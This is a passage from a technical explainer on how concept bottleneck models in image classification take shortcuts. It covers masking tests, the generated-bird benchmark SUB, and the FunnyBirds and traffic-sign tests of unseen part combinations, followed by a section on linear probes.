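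The same seven-layer model had a locality leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value, but it did much better when tested with masking. Covering a shape changed that shape's scores by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed them by only 0.052. If triangles and squares are equally common, we would expect an average change of 0.5 when a perfect score loses all information about the shape. By this test, each shape's scores depended almost entirely on the right part of the image.

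### Covering the part

Raman and colleagues also applied masking to CUB and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. They tested a standard CBM, a CEM, and two other variants. A probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, to express uncertainty. A label-free CBM needs no human concept labels, because a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model estimates whether they are present.

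| Images | Model | Change when own region is covered | Change when unrelated region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Simple shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
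| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, covering the right part of the image changed a concept's score hardly more than covering a wrong part did, for every model tested. The standard CBM did somewhat better on COCO, where covering an object changed that object's score about 1.5 times as much as covering a different object did.

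On the simple shapes, the ranking of the models depends on the measure. The CEM (0.724) and the probabilistic CBM (0.635) had lower locality leakage than the standard CBM, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend both designs. But covering an unrelated shape affected these two models' scores almost as much as covering the right one, and the standard CBM did clearly better on this test.

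The CUB numbers may be small partly because the formula averages over all concepts, including the many that a given bird doesn't have. A score that is already near zero can hardly fall further when the part is masked, so even a well-grounded model might show a small average change. The gap between the two columns is more informative than their size, but hard to interpret when both numbers are tiny. The probabilistic CBM's 0.008 and 0.007 show that its scores hardly change under either mask, but not which part of the bird the scores come from. The uncovered parts may be enough to identify the species.

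The masks could also have been too small. On CUB, each mask covered the area around the part's centre up to 30% of the image width, but left out anything closer to another part's centre. Much of a large wing may therefore have stayed visible. For tails, the researchers removed that limit and tried a range of mask sizes. Even the largest masks, which badly distorted the picture, barely changed confident scores for tail colour and shape. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black didn't change the overall pattern either.

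Later tests avoided the problem of absent concepts. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the box around a concept only if the concept was present. On CUB, a label-free CBM's scores kept 87% of their value on average after this. A variant trained with boxes from an object detector kept 90%, so training with concept locations did not make its scores depend more on those locations.

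The blurring test by Saralajew and colleagues also used only concepts that were present. The CEM's scores fell by just 0.003 more when the right part was blurred than when an unrelated part was. Raman and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.001 for the CEM, so absent concepts don't explain that result. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the earlier CUB results as a sign that concept predictions are insensitive to the concept's region.

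### Covering a part is not the same as replacing it

If the score for a tail concept stays high when the tail is covered, it must depend on other parts of the image. Inferring the tail from those parts often works for familiar birds, and fails only when the tail isn't the kind that usually goes with the rest of the bird.

Masking the tail removes the evidence it provides without adding any evidence against a black tail, so it can't show how the model would score a crow with a white tail. Suppose two models add up evidence for "black tail" on a log-odds scale, where 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5. In both, a crow's body adds 3. A visible black tail adds 4 in model A and 2 in model B, and a visible white tail subtracts the same amount.

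| | Black tail visible | Tail covered | White tail visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.27 |
| Score from model B | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.73 |

Covering the tail lowers the "black tail" score by about 0.05 in model A and 0.04 in model B, so both models look almost equally insensitive to the tail. But if the crow's body had a white tail, only model B would still wrongly detect a black one.

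## What happens when one attribute of a familiar bird is replaced?

Replacing one attribute of a familiar bird shows whether a concept score depends on that attribute or on the rest of the bird. CUB contains no such birds, so Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 images of them for a benchmark called SUB. Each image shows one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a Cardinal with a spotted breast. CUB's training images include both the species and the attribute, but its class-level labels never pair them.

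### Two pictures from the same noise

Describing such a bird to an image generator is often not enough to produce it, apparently because image generators also have trouble with unfamiliar combinations. When Bader and colleagues asked FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it generated one with the usual blue crown.

FLUX.1-dev is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts and subtracts noise until a picture remains. Bader and colleagues run this process twice in parallel from the same starting noise to get the yellow crown, a method they call Tied Diffusion Guidance. One prompt describes a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, and the other describes only a bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to generate. At each step, the method compares the two noise predictions element by element. It averages the two predictions for the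 share $\eta$ of elements that differ least and leaves the other elements unchanged.

Let time $t$ run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). For colours and shapes, $\eta$ is 1 until $t = 0.9$, and then

$$\eta = \left(\frac{t-0.2}{0.7}\right)^{10}$$

until it reaches 0 at $t = 0.2$. The tie therefore loosens quickly. At $t = 0.8$ the method averages 21% of the elements, and at $t = 0.7$ only 3%. The idea is that the early steps put a yellow crown into both pictures and the later steps turn one of them into a Blue Jay. The researchers then discard the other picture.

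Patterns and beak shapes needed a more specific second prompt than "a bird". For a Cardinal with a spotted breast, that prompt names a Brown Thrasher, whose breast is naturally spotted. Patterns were the hardest to change, and for them the two runs stay fully tied until $t = 0.6$.

### From 1,485 pairings to 768

The method still failed often, so the researchers spent most of their effort on filtering. They first generated 20 ordinary images of each CUB species and kept the 33 species for which an existing bird classifier classified all 20 correctly. They then kept the 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.

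This gave 1,485 pairings of a species with an attribute. For each pairing, the researchers generated 500 images and asked InternVL which value of the attribute was visible. They discarded the images it got wrong and kept the 50 it got right with the most confidence. They dropped any pairing with fewer than 50 correct images, which left 831 pairings.

Four volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed every attribute that the volunteers found clearly present in fewer than 90% of images. They also removed pairings in which the attribute was unreliable or too much else about the bird had changed. The final set, SUB, has 32 attributes and 768 pairings, with 50 images per pairing. The paper uses a yellow crown as its main illustration, but the only crown colours in SUB are grey, white, black and pink.

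This filter favours easy images, because it keeps only those in which an automatic system identified the new attribute with high confidence. If a model misses the attribute, an unclear picture is therefore unlikely to be the reason. FLUX also draws the chosen species recognisably, which should make a species-based shortcut easier to detect.

### Two scores

Suppose an image shows a Blue Jay with a white crown instead of a blue one. The detection score is the share of such images on which a model predicts the new attribute, "white crown". The removal score is the share on which it doesn't predict the old one, "blue crown". For CBMs, a concept counts as predicted if its score is at least 0.5.

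A model that reads the crown correctly scores 100% on both detection and removal. A model that recognises the Blue Jay and copies its row from the label table scores 0% on both. One that marks every attribute as absent scores 0% on detection and 100% on removal, and random guessing gives 50% on each.

| | New attribute detected | Removed attribute not reported | Accuracy on CUB, same attributes | Accuracy on CUB, all concepts |
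|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Per-concept CBM | 0.39% | 100% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 82.5% |

"Independent" and "joint" are training modes here. The per-concept CBM trains a separate network for each concept. The models' scores cover only 17 of SUB's 32 attributes because the other 15 are not among the 112 that CBMs usually learn.

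People score lower than the models on CUB only because the researchers calculated the human score as how often a crowdworker's label for one photograph matched the majority label for the species. The models trained on those majority labels.

### Species shortcut or reluctance to say "present"?

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted species instead of reading them from the image. They also stress that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected by chance. However, 50% is a poor baseline here. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a sensible concept predictor outputs "present" much less than half of the time. If its prediction for an unfamiliar picture is uncertain, it will tend to output "absent", which lowers the detection score even if it doesn't infer concepts from the species.

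The per-concept CBM detected the new attribute on 0.39% of images and never reported the removed one, so it was probably marking almost every attribute absent. Its result doesn't show whether separate networks prevent shortcuts, which was the reason for testing it.

Changing the labels had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels with soft labels that reflect the annotators' confidence, the independent CBM's detection score dropped from 40.8% to 12.9%, while its removal score rose from 51.6% to 94.0%. The joint CBM's detection score dropped from 34.3% to 5.8%, and its removal score also rose to 94.0%. The softer targets more likely kept most scores below 0.5 than made the models far more dependent on the species. Bader and colleagues note that some models may just predict "absent" more often.

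A general tendency to predict "absent" can't explain the results of the two standard CBMs, though, because it would have reduced predictions of both the removed attribute and the new one. Both models often predicted the removed attribute, and did so more often than the new one. The independent CBM predicted the removed attribute on 48.4% of images and the new one on 40.8%. For the joint CBM, the figures were 46.0% and 34.3%.

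The drop from familiar birds is also real, but it is smaller than it looks in the table, because the CUB accuracies count every label, present or absent, while the detection score counts only present attributes. We can roughly estimate a detection score for CUB. If the per-concept CBM also called nearly everything absent on CUB photographs, its 78.3% accuracy means that about 22% of the labels for these attributes are "present". The independent CBM got 4.1% of the labels wrong. Even if all its errors were missed attributes, it detected at least four fifths of the present attributes on familiar birds, compared with two fifths on SUB.

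This supports the view that something other than the visible part influences the scores, though not necessarily the species. The removed value is by definition typical of its species, but it may also be more common in CUB than its replacement. If so, a model that favours common values would report the removed value too often, even without recognising any species. Colour elsewhere on the bird could also influence the scores. A Blue Jay with a white crown still has blue wings, so a model may detect the blue correctly but assign it to the wrong part.

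The standard CBMs kept reporting the removed attribute on slightly less than half of the images where they recognised the species, whereas pure copiers would do so on nearly all of them. Some of the birds also no longer looked like their species. The volunteers still recognised the original bird in more than half of the images they checked for 27 of the 33 species, but in more than 90% for only 10. A model that mistook the bird for another species and copied that species' attributes could get either score right by accident.

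The CEM fits the species explanation least well, since it predicted the new attribute on 45.7% of images and the removed one on only 12.8%. But it may not be a typical CEM, because its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 81.3%, while the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels reached 94.9%.

### A retest that compares the two values directly

In November 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a retest of SUB with new models and a measure that isn't affected by a model's general tendency to mark attributes as absent. For each image, they checked whether a model scored the new value higher than the value most typical of the species. If the new "white crown" scores 0.3 and the typical "blue crown" 0.1, the model ranks the new value higher, even though it would fail SUB's detection test. They calculated the share of images in which the new value ranked higher,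 then did the same for real photographs of the same species. Most of these photographs show the typical value, so a good model should rarely rank the new value higher on them.

The comparison, which was chosen after the other results were known, included three kinds of model. The joint reader predicts all attributes from the whole bird. The attribute-prototype model learns one feature pattern per attribute and searches the image for the best match. Each isolated reader receives only a crop around its own body region. All three kinds were trained on class-level labels.

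| | New value ranked higher on SUB | Same value ranked higher on real photographs | Difference, in points | New attribute detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reader | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 | 20.0% |
| Attribute-prototype model | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 | 35.6% |
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 | 30.1% |

The joint reader detected the new attribute on only 20.0% of images but ranked it above the typical value on 44.4%. SUB's detection score therefore overstates the failure. Still, on more than half of the images, the joint reader did not rank the new attribute above the one it had replaced.

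The attribute-prototype model ranked the new value higher more often than the other models did. But it also did so on nearly a third of real photographs, where that value was usually wrong, so part of its apparent success came from a general tendency to rank other values higher. The difference between its rates on generated and real images was no larger than the joint reader's.

Per-image labels seem to help. With them, the joint reader ranked the new value higher on 52.3% of images and the isolated readers on 62.8%. In the original test, per-image labels seemed to make detection worse, lowering the independent CBM's score from 40.8% to 32.8%. But its removal score rose from 51.6% to 73.6%, which suggests that the model mainly became less likely to predict "present". Ngo and colleagues don't give the corresponding rates on real photographs for the models with per-image labels, so part of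 the improvement could come from a general tendency to rank other values higher.

The best test of the species explanation uses species that the models had not seen in training. If a model fails because it has memorised each species' attributes, it should do better on these species, but the results barely changed. The joint reader ranked the new value higher on 45.7% of these images, compared with 44.4% for familiar species, and the isolated readers' results differed by less than a point (56.7% and 55.9%). Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

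A weaker version of the species explanation remains possible. SUB includes four woodpecker species and three hummingbird species, and a model that was not trained on one of them may still treat it as a close relative. Even for an unfamiliar species, a model could also rely on associations between parts, common attribute values, and colours from elsewhere on the bird.

### Eyes and other small parts

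The results differed widely between body regions. When the new attribute was not on the head, the isolated readers ranked it above the typical value on 71.9% of images, compared with 52.5% for the joint reader. For head attributes, the two were almost equal, at 33.2% and 32.9%, while the attribute-prototype model reached 57.3%. The head crop provides 112 attributes at once, so one head attribute can still influence another.

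To test this, Ngo and colleagues replaced the head reader with five smaller ones, for the bill, crown and forehead, eye, throat, and nape. The share for head attributes rose to 42.0%, while the rate on real photographs stayed at about 6%. The share for crowns and foreheads rose from 42.8% to 53.7%. Five readers also have more capacity than one, so these increases don't prove that attributes within the head crop had influenced one another.

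Eye colour barely improved, with the single head reader ranking the substitute colour above the typical one on 0.3% of images and the separate eye reader doing so on 1.7%. On real photographs, the isolated readers never ranked the substitute colour higher. They may have learned to give the most common eye colour every time, in which case neither the species nor the other parts of the head would affect their answer.

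The attribute-prototype model ranked the new eye colour higher on 77.5% of SUB images, but also on 65.8% of real photographs, so it hardly distinguished between them. Without eye colours, which make up 27% of the head images, the model's share for head attributes falls from 57% to about 50%, while the five smaller readers' share rises from 42% to about 57%. Much of the model's lead on head attributes therefore came from eye colour, which it could barely read.

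### What generated birds can and can't test

None of the CBMs had been trained on generated images, so part of their poor performance may come from the style of the pictures rather than the unfamiliar combination. A simple control would be to generate an ordinary Blue Jay with the same software and check whether the CBM still detects its blue crown. Bader and colleagues report no such control for the CBMs. *CounterCount* (2026), a test of how vision-language models count, includes a similar control by pairing each altered picture, such as a giraffe with five heads, with an unaltered one from the same generator with the same viewpoint, lighting and background.

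The retest partly addresses this problem by comparing two scores on the same image. A change in style that lowered both scores equally would not affect their ranking, but one that made blue harder to recognise than white would still affect it. The real photographs show how often a model prefers the substitute value even when no attribute has been replaced, but they can't show how it would score an unaltered generated bird.

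People can easily see the new attribute in the pictures. In the first study, volunteers gave it an average rating of 98.9% for being present. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Bader and colleagues used the same study to remove unsuitable attributes. A second study avoided this problem by asking volunteers to choose the visible value from a list, with three images for each pairing. They chose the intended value 94.0% of the time. For the same 17 attributes in CUB, the original crowdworkers agreed with a class-level label of "present" only 57.5% of the time.

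People's success shows that the generated images contain the information, but not that a network trained only on photographs can extract it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces artificial benchmarks for CBMs, recommends using them alongside tests on real data, and to diagnose models rather than rank them. The same caution applies to SUB. A model that reports the removed attribute on almost half of the images has a problem worth investigating, but a model that leads by a few points in detection may only be more likely to predict "present".

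### Vision-language models

A CBM trained on CUB learns from a few thousand bird photographs. Bader and colleagues also tested whether far larger and more varied training data would solve the problem. They used six vision-language models from the CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families, which train on image-text pairs and score how well a phrase fits an image. Because these models don't easily give yes-or-no answers about single attributes, the researchers compared the image with every value in the attribute's group, such as all crown colours, plus "none", and counted the best match as the answer.

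Guessing would give the new value 9.3% of the time on average, so these results aren't comparable with the CBM scores above. The six models picked it on 39.2% to 46.8% of images, with EVA-CLIP the highest, so they made substantial use of the picture. People picked it on 92.4%. InternVL, also a vision-language model, helped select the images, which may have made the test easier for these models too.

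The models still chose the removed value on 18.3% to 26.9% of images, compared with 2.7% for people. It made up between a third and a half of the models' wrong answers, whereas it would have made up about a tenth if those answers had been spread evenly over the other options. This calculation is approximate because the removal score leaves out images for which the class-level labels list no old value. The models may also have chosen the removed value because its colour is still visible elsewhere on the bird, so these results don't prove that they inferred it from the species either.

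SUB's vision-language results cover models released between 2021 and early 2025. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from other altered images. It examined three small multimodal language models, in which a visual encoder processes an image and a language model then answers questions in text. All three scored close to zero on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs.

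Li and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the information about the extra leg or failed to use it. They trained an image decoder to redraw pictures from the image representations in each language model's last layer. The decoder trained only on ordinary images, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg by itself. Human annotators counted the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. The information had therefore reached the last layer, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. A language model's failure to use visual information can't explain the errors of CLIP and the similar models on SUB, since they match an image directly to a phrase without a language model in between.

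## What happens when a whole class is a new combination of known parts?

SUB can test a model's concept scores but not the class it predicts from them, because the altered birds have no correct class. No species in the label table has a Blue Jay's body and a white crown, for example. Ngo and colleagues tested both by leaving whole classes out of training but keeping their rows in the ontology, so a model that identified every part correctly could still name the bird's class. Concept models trained in the standard way rarely named it correctly. When they assigned a class to one of these birds, they were wrong more than nine times in ten, and they mostly chose a class from training.

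### Fifty computer-generated classes

The main test uses the *FunnyBirds* dataset (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023). Each bird has the same neutral body, with one of 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. The 50 classes are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations. The rendered images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, so the images show enough to tell the classes apart.

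This design avoids two problems that made the CUB and SUB results hard to interpret. The ontology contains no errors, because the generator builds each bird from its class's row. Familiar and new classes also come from the same renderer, so differences in picture style can't explain a model's failures on the new ones.

Ngo and colleagues chose the new classes by going through the 50 classes in random order and holding one out whenever every part variant still appeared among the remaining classes. They stopped at ten classes, and made three splits this way. In each split, the models trained on 12,000 images of the 40 familiar classes, and the test included 2,100 images of the ten new ones. Every variant appears in training, but each in few classes. With nine tails spread over 40 classes, the average tail appears in four or five, so a bird's other parts are good predictors of its tail.

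The joint CBM in this test is one ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, with five outputs that each predict the variant of one part. The CEM's own label predictor covers only the 40 familiar classes, so Ngo and colleagues passed the CEM's part predictions through the ontology, as they did for the joint CBM.

### From five readings to a certificate

For each part, the model reports the most probable variant, or nothing if that probability falls below a threshold. A decoder then rules out every class in the ontology that conflicts with a reported variant. If exactly one class remains, the decoder issues a certificate naming it; otherwise it abstains. Certified risk is the share of certificates that name the wrong class, and coverage is the share of images that get a certificate.

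The computer-generated bird described earlier, whose wing the joint CBM predicted from its beak, belongs to class 24, which was not in the training data. Class 24 differs only in the wing from class 10, which was in the training data. If a model identifies all five parts correctly, the wing rules out class 10, the other parts rule out the remaining 48 classes, and the certificate gives class 24. The joint CBM got the wing wrong, so the certificate gave class 10.

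A random mistake would usually not have this effect. If we change one part of a class to another variant at random, the result matches one of the other 49 classes only about 2% of the time, because the 50 classes fill so few of the 2,592 combinations. Otherwise, a full set of five readings matches no class and the decoder abstains. Checking the readings against the ontology therefore catches most single mistakes, unless the mistakes tend to reproduce an existing class.

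### Familiar names for new birds

| | Joint CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| New classes: certified risk | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| New classes: coverage | 46% | 46% |
| New classes: accuracy with all 50 classes as options | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| New classes: accuracy with only the ten new classes as options | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Familiar classes: accuracy | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The accuracy on familiar classes looks low because many test images lack a part, so even a perfect reader would reach only about 72%. For every 100 images of new classes, the joint CBM produced about 43 wrong certificates, 3 correct ones and 54 abstentions.

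In a retrained joint CBM, 2,798 of the 2,805 wrong certificates (99.8%) were for a familiar class, although the decoder has no information about which classes are familiar. Picking at random among the 49 wrong classes would have given a familiar class 82% of the time. Some new classes have no near-twin such as class 10. They differ from every familiar class in at least two parts, so a full set of readings needs at least two errors to match a familiar class. Certified risk on these classes was still 94–97%, compared with 79–94% on classes that had a near-twin.

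The certificates went wrong because the joint CBM misread parts of the new classes, especially tails. On familiar classes, it read each part correctly 94–99% of the time. On new classes, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and only 26% for tails, where guessing among the nine variants would give 11%. One wrong reading is enough to rule out the true class, so misread tails alone made the certificate wrong on most images where the model reported one.

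Accepting only confident predictions doesn't help. When Ngo and colleagues ranked the joint CBM's predictions by confidence, 93% of roughly the top half were wrong, as were 98.7% of the top quarter and all of the top tenth. The model may be most confident when the rest of the bird looks most like a familiar class.

A small or undertrained network doesn't explain the high risk either. The joint CBM's certified risk was 89% and 96% with two larger networks, and 95% with CLIP's image encoder. After 30 passes through the data instead of five, the risk was still 94% for the joint CBM and 91% for the CEM.

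### Birds with missing parts

Missing parts are the most obvious weakness of this test. Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds to measure how much each part matters to a classifier by removing parts and seeing what changes. Blanking out pixels in an ordinary photograph produces an image unlike anything in training, so a model may behave unexpectedly. To address this, they also removed parts from many training images and counted every class that fitted the remaining parts as correct. The standard concept models, however, had to name the missing parts as well.

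About 40% of the test images of new classes also lacked at least one part. A perfect reader could narrow these down to a single class only 28% of the time, so abstaining on them is usually right. For complete birds, that figure rises to 94%. Yet 90% of the joint CBM's certificates for complete birds of new classes were still wrong, at 51% coverage, compared with 6% for complete birds of familiar classes, at 97% coverage.

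Missing parts in the test images therefore explain little of the failure, though missing parts in the training images probably contribute more. But a joint CBM trained only on visible parts, with a separate detector to flag missing ones, still had a certified risk of 60%.

These figures also suggest that the problem could easily go unnoticed in use. If one complete bird in ten belonged to a new class, the overall certified risk would be about 11%, not much above the 6% for familiar birds. But new classes would account for nearly half of the wrong certificates while receiving only one in 18 of all certificates.

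Ngo and colleagues list the complete-bird comparison, the longer training and the count of familiar names as post hoc analyses, which they decided on after seeing a result. The risk is between 90% and 98% whichever subgroup is used, so this is less of a concern than it would be if the conclusion depended on a small difference between subgroups.

### Why accuracy among new classes looks respectable

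Research on recognising classes without training examples, known as zero-shot learning, traditionally offers only the new classes as possible answers. By this measure, the joint CBM was right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. This score does not require every part reading to be correct. Instead of crossing out classes, a softer decoder picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_g \log p_g(C_g(y)),$$

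where $C_g(y)$ is the variant that class $y$ has for part $g$, and $p_g$ is the probability that the model gives to that variant.

The class 24 bird's misread wing counts against class 24 and in favour of class 10, but class 10 isn't among the ten options. The beak, eyes, feet and tail still favour class 24 over most of the others, so the model still classifies the bird correctly. When the 40 familiar classes are added to the options, the model chooses class 10 instead. Across all new birds, that change lowered the joint CBM's accuracy from 68% to 8.7%.

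Its part readings rarely matched a new class exactly, even when the decoder could choose only among the ten new classes. Under that restriction, the decoder issued certificates for only 4.8% of images, and 26% of those certificates were wrong. The traditional score also hardly separates good designs from bad ones. Four other designs scored between 78% and 81%, but their certified risks ranged from 0.4% for isolated readers to 79%.

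*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) found the same discrepancy in older attribute models. One of these, direct attribute prediction, predicts attributes and then picks the class that fits them best, much like a CBM with a fixed table. On CUB, it recognised 38.8% of birds from 50 held-out species when those were the only options, but 4.0% when the 150 familiar species were options too. Chao and colleagues argued that the first test is unrealistic because familiar classes are often the most common in practice.

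They attributed the drop to higher scores for familiar classes, since training includes no images of new classes to push those scores down. In Ngo and colleagues' test, the decoder learns nothing from data, so any preference for familiar classes must come from the part readings.

### How much of this is copying?

A part reading could favour familiar classes because the model copies it from another part. To check this, Ngo and colleagues examined every part that the joint CBM misread on a new class. They counted an error as a copy if the wrong variant was the one that most often accompanied any of the bird's other parts in training. By this definition, 75% of the errors were copies.

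This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many wrong answers would count as copies by chance. There are only three kinds of eye, so a wrong answer has two possible values. The beak, feet, tail and wings each usually appear with a particular kind of eye, and those kinds often include both wrong values. If wrong answers followed how common each variant is, 60% would count as copies. If every wrong variant were equally likely, 53% would.

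The excess over chance is therefore 15 points. If some errors are true copies and the rest match at the 60% rate, true copies make up about 38% of the errors, because $0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.60 \approx 0.75$. This rough estimate suggests that copying is common but does not explain most of the errors.

A more direct test covers the suspected source. Suppose a model may be copying part $j$ from part $i$. The usual companion is the variant of part $j$ that most often accompanied this bird's variant of part $i$ in training. Let $v_{ij}$ be the share of images on which the model reports the usual companion while part $i$ is visible, and $h_{ij}$ the share on which it does so while part $i$ is covered. Ngo and colleagues measure copying by the difference

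$$\lambda_{j \leftarrow i} = v_{ij} - h_{ij}.$$

They use only images where both parts are visible and the usual companion is the wrong answer. Covering a part means painting its pixels grey.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose red beaks usually came with striped wings in training, and we have 1,000 images of new birds with red beaks and plain wings. The model predicts striped wings on 150 of them when the beak is visible and on 90 when it is covered. Then $\lambda_{\text{wing} \leftarrow \text{beak}} = 0.15 - 0.09 = 0.06$, so seeing the beak raises the rate of this mistake by six percentage points. The remaining 90 errors could be ordinary misreadings, or the model could be relying on the tail.

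The real $\lambda$, averaged over all 20 ordered pairs of parts, was 0.055 for the joint CBM and 0.048 for the CEM. The joint CBM's value was positive in all three splits (0.065, 0.056 and 0.045). When the source part was visible, the joint CBM reported that part's usual companion in 12–16% of eligible cases. Covering the source part removed about two fifths of these errors. For isolated readers, $\lambda$ was −0.004.

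This is better evidence of copying than the 75%, because the wrong answer becomes rarer when its suspected source is hidden. But $\lambda$ can be too low, because covering the beak or the tail changes nothing if either one alone suggests striped wings strongly enough. It can also be too high if a grey patch disturbs the network in other ways, a problem Hesse and colleagues describe with masking pixels. $\lambda$ also can't be converted into a share of wrong certificates, because it measures a change in individual readings.

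Unlike these errors, reasoning shortcuts can persist even when the training data include every combination, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes. A copied wing would raise the joint CBM's training loss as soon as the missing combinations appeared.

### Errors with little measurable copying

Giving each part its own network removes the shared features, but each network still receives the whole bird as input. With five such networks, certified risk on new classes fell to 33%, at 32% coverage. In a retraining of this design, the average $\lambda$ was only about 0.012. With $\lambda$ that low, we would expect far fewer wrong certificates if copying from single parts fully explained them.

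The average hides some copying. Ngo and colleagues also trained a version in which each network learned only from images that showed its part. In that version, $\lambda$ for guessing the tail from the wing was between 0.06 and 0.10, while no other pair exceeded 0.026. Tails also had the most errors, accounting for 66% of the version's wrong readings. But it misread 27% of visible tails, so copying from the wing probably explains only a minority of those mistakes.

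Saliency maps also give no sign that other parts are the main source of the errors. For this version, the map peaked on the named part in 86% of correct readings but only 30% of wrong ones. In wrong readings, the peak fell on another part in 14% of cases and on the body or background in 60%. The misread parts were often tiny, with a median visible area of 38 pixels, compared with 171 for parts read correctly. A small or unclear part could make the network uncertain and the map diffuse, so the maps don't show that the background caused the errors. Ngo and colleagues say they have not established why training on the full image produces these errors.

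### Real traffic signs

FunnyBirds is a synthetic dataset in which parts were combined at random. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues used real photographs, but only of familiar species. Traffic signs allow a test on real images of new classes.

Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) gathered 100,000 street-level photographs from around the world for *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* and defined 313 classes of sign. Signs use a few shapes and colours to convey meaning. European regulatory signs, for instance, are typically round with a red border. A sign's frame is therefore a strong hint about its pictogram, the symbol inside.

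Ngo and colleagues described each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text, which gave 244 combinations. In each of three splits, they held out 49 combinations but kept every attribute value in training. They excluded signs that the annotators had marked as partly hidden, which avoids the missing-part problem of FunnyBirds.

The joint CBM did even worse on the signs than on the birds. It certified 42% of the signs with new combinations, and 99.8% of those certificates were wrong. On familiar combinations, it certified at least 94% of signs and was wrong about 1% of the time. Its accuracy on pictograms fell from 98% on familiar combinations to 30% on new ones. The traditional score, with only the new combinations as options, was again much higher, at 59% compared with 1.8% when all combinations were options.

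Copying is much easier to detect here because, with 141 possible pictograms, a wrong answer rarely matches the frame by accident. When the joint CBM misread a pictogram, 84% of its wrong answers were pictograms that had appeared with the same frame in training. If its wrong answers had followed how common each pictogram is, the figure would have been about 18%. The model's error rate on pictograms was also 70 percentage points higher when the true pictogram had never appeared with that sign's shape in training.

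*Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026) applies a similar measure to real video, where a model has to name an action as a verb and an object. The measure is the share of errors on unseen verb-object pairs in which the model predicts a pair that was frequent in training. In models built on CLIP, this share grew along with the accuracy gap between seen and unseen pairs.

The traffic-sign risk is so high partly because signs resemble one another more closely than the FunnyBirds classes do. Of the 244 combinations, 218, including nearly all the new ones, differ from some other combination in only one value. A model that misreads only the pictogram can therefore mistake a new sign for a familiar one. In 54% of the joint CBM's wrong certificates, only the pictogram was wrong.

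Rare pictograms are another source of error. The joint CBM misread 21% of signs with pictograms in the most common third, but 58% to 76% in the other two thirds. Some of these errors may come from too few examples rather than an unfamiliar pairing. Isolated readers also failed on most of the new signs they certified, so hiding the frame is not enough to solve the problem.

The sign ontology is less reliable than the one for FunnyBirds. Ngo and colleagues derived it from the names of the sign classes and corrected 728 of its 2,000 entries by looking at examples. An error remaining in a new sign's row would make a correct reading count as wrong. A few such errors could raise the measured risk, but they wouldn't explain why the wrong pictograms so often match the frame.

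## Do concepts extracted from already trained networks hold up better?

The concept models in the FunnyBirds and traffic-sign tests learned both the concepts and their usual pairings from labels. Extracting concepts from an ordinary trained network might avoid this, because nobody trained that network to reproduce a list of attributes for each class. But the extraction method also learns from examples, so it can still confuse concepts that usually appear together.

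### Probes and concept activation vectors

When a network processes an image, each layer produces a vector of numbers $a$, called its activations. To find the concept "horse", researchers collect activations from images with and without horses and fit a linear classifier to them. This classifier, called a linear probe, computes a score $w \cdot a + b$ and classifies the image as containing a horse if the score is positive. The direction of $w$, along which the score rises fastest, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "horse".

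A probe's high accuracy on test images doesn't show that it has found the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained standard probes on a ResNet50 and collected images that each probe wrongly classified as containing its concept. For each concept, they then trained a second probe with these false positives as its only "positive" examples. The second probe for "horse", for example, was trained without any images of horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second probes were 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing.

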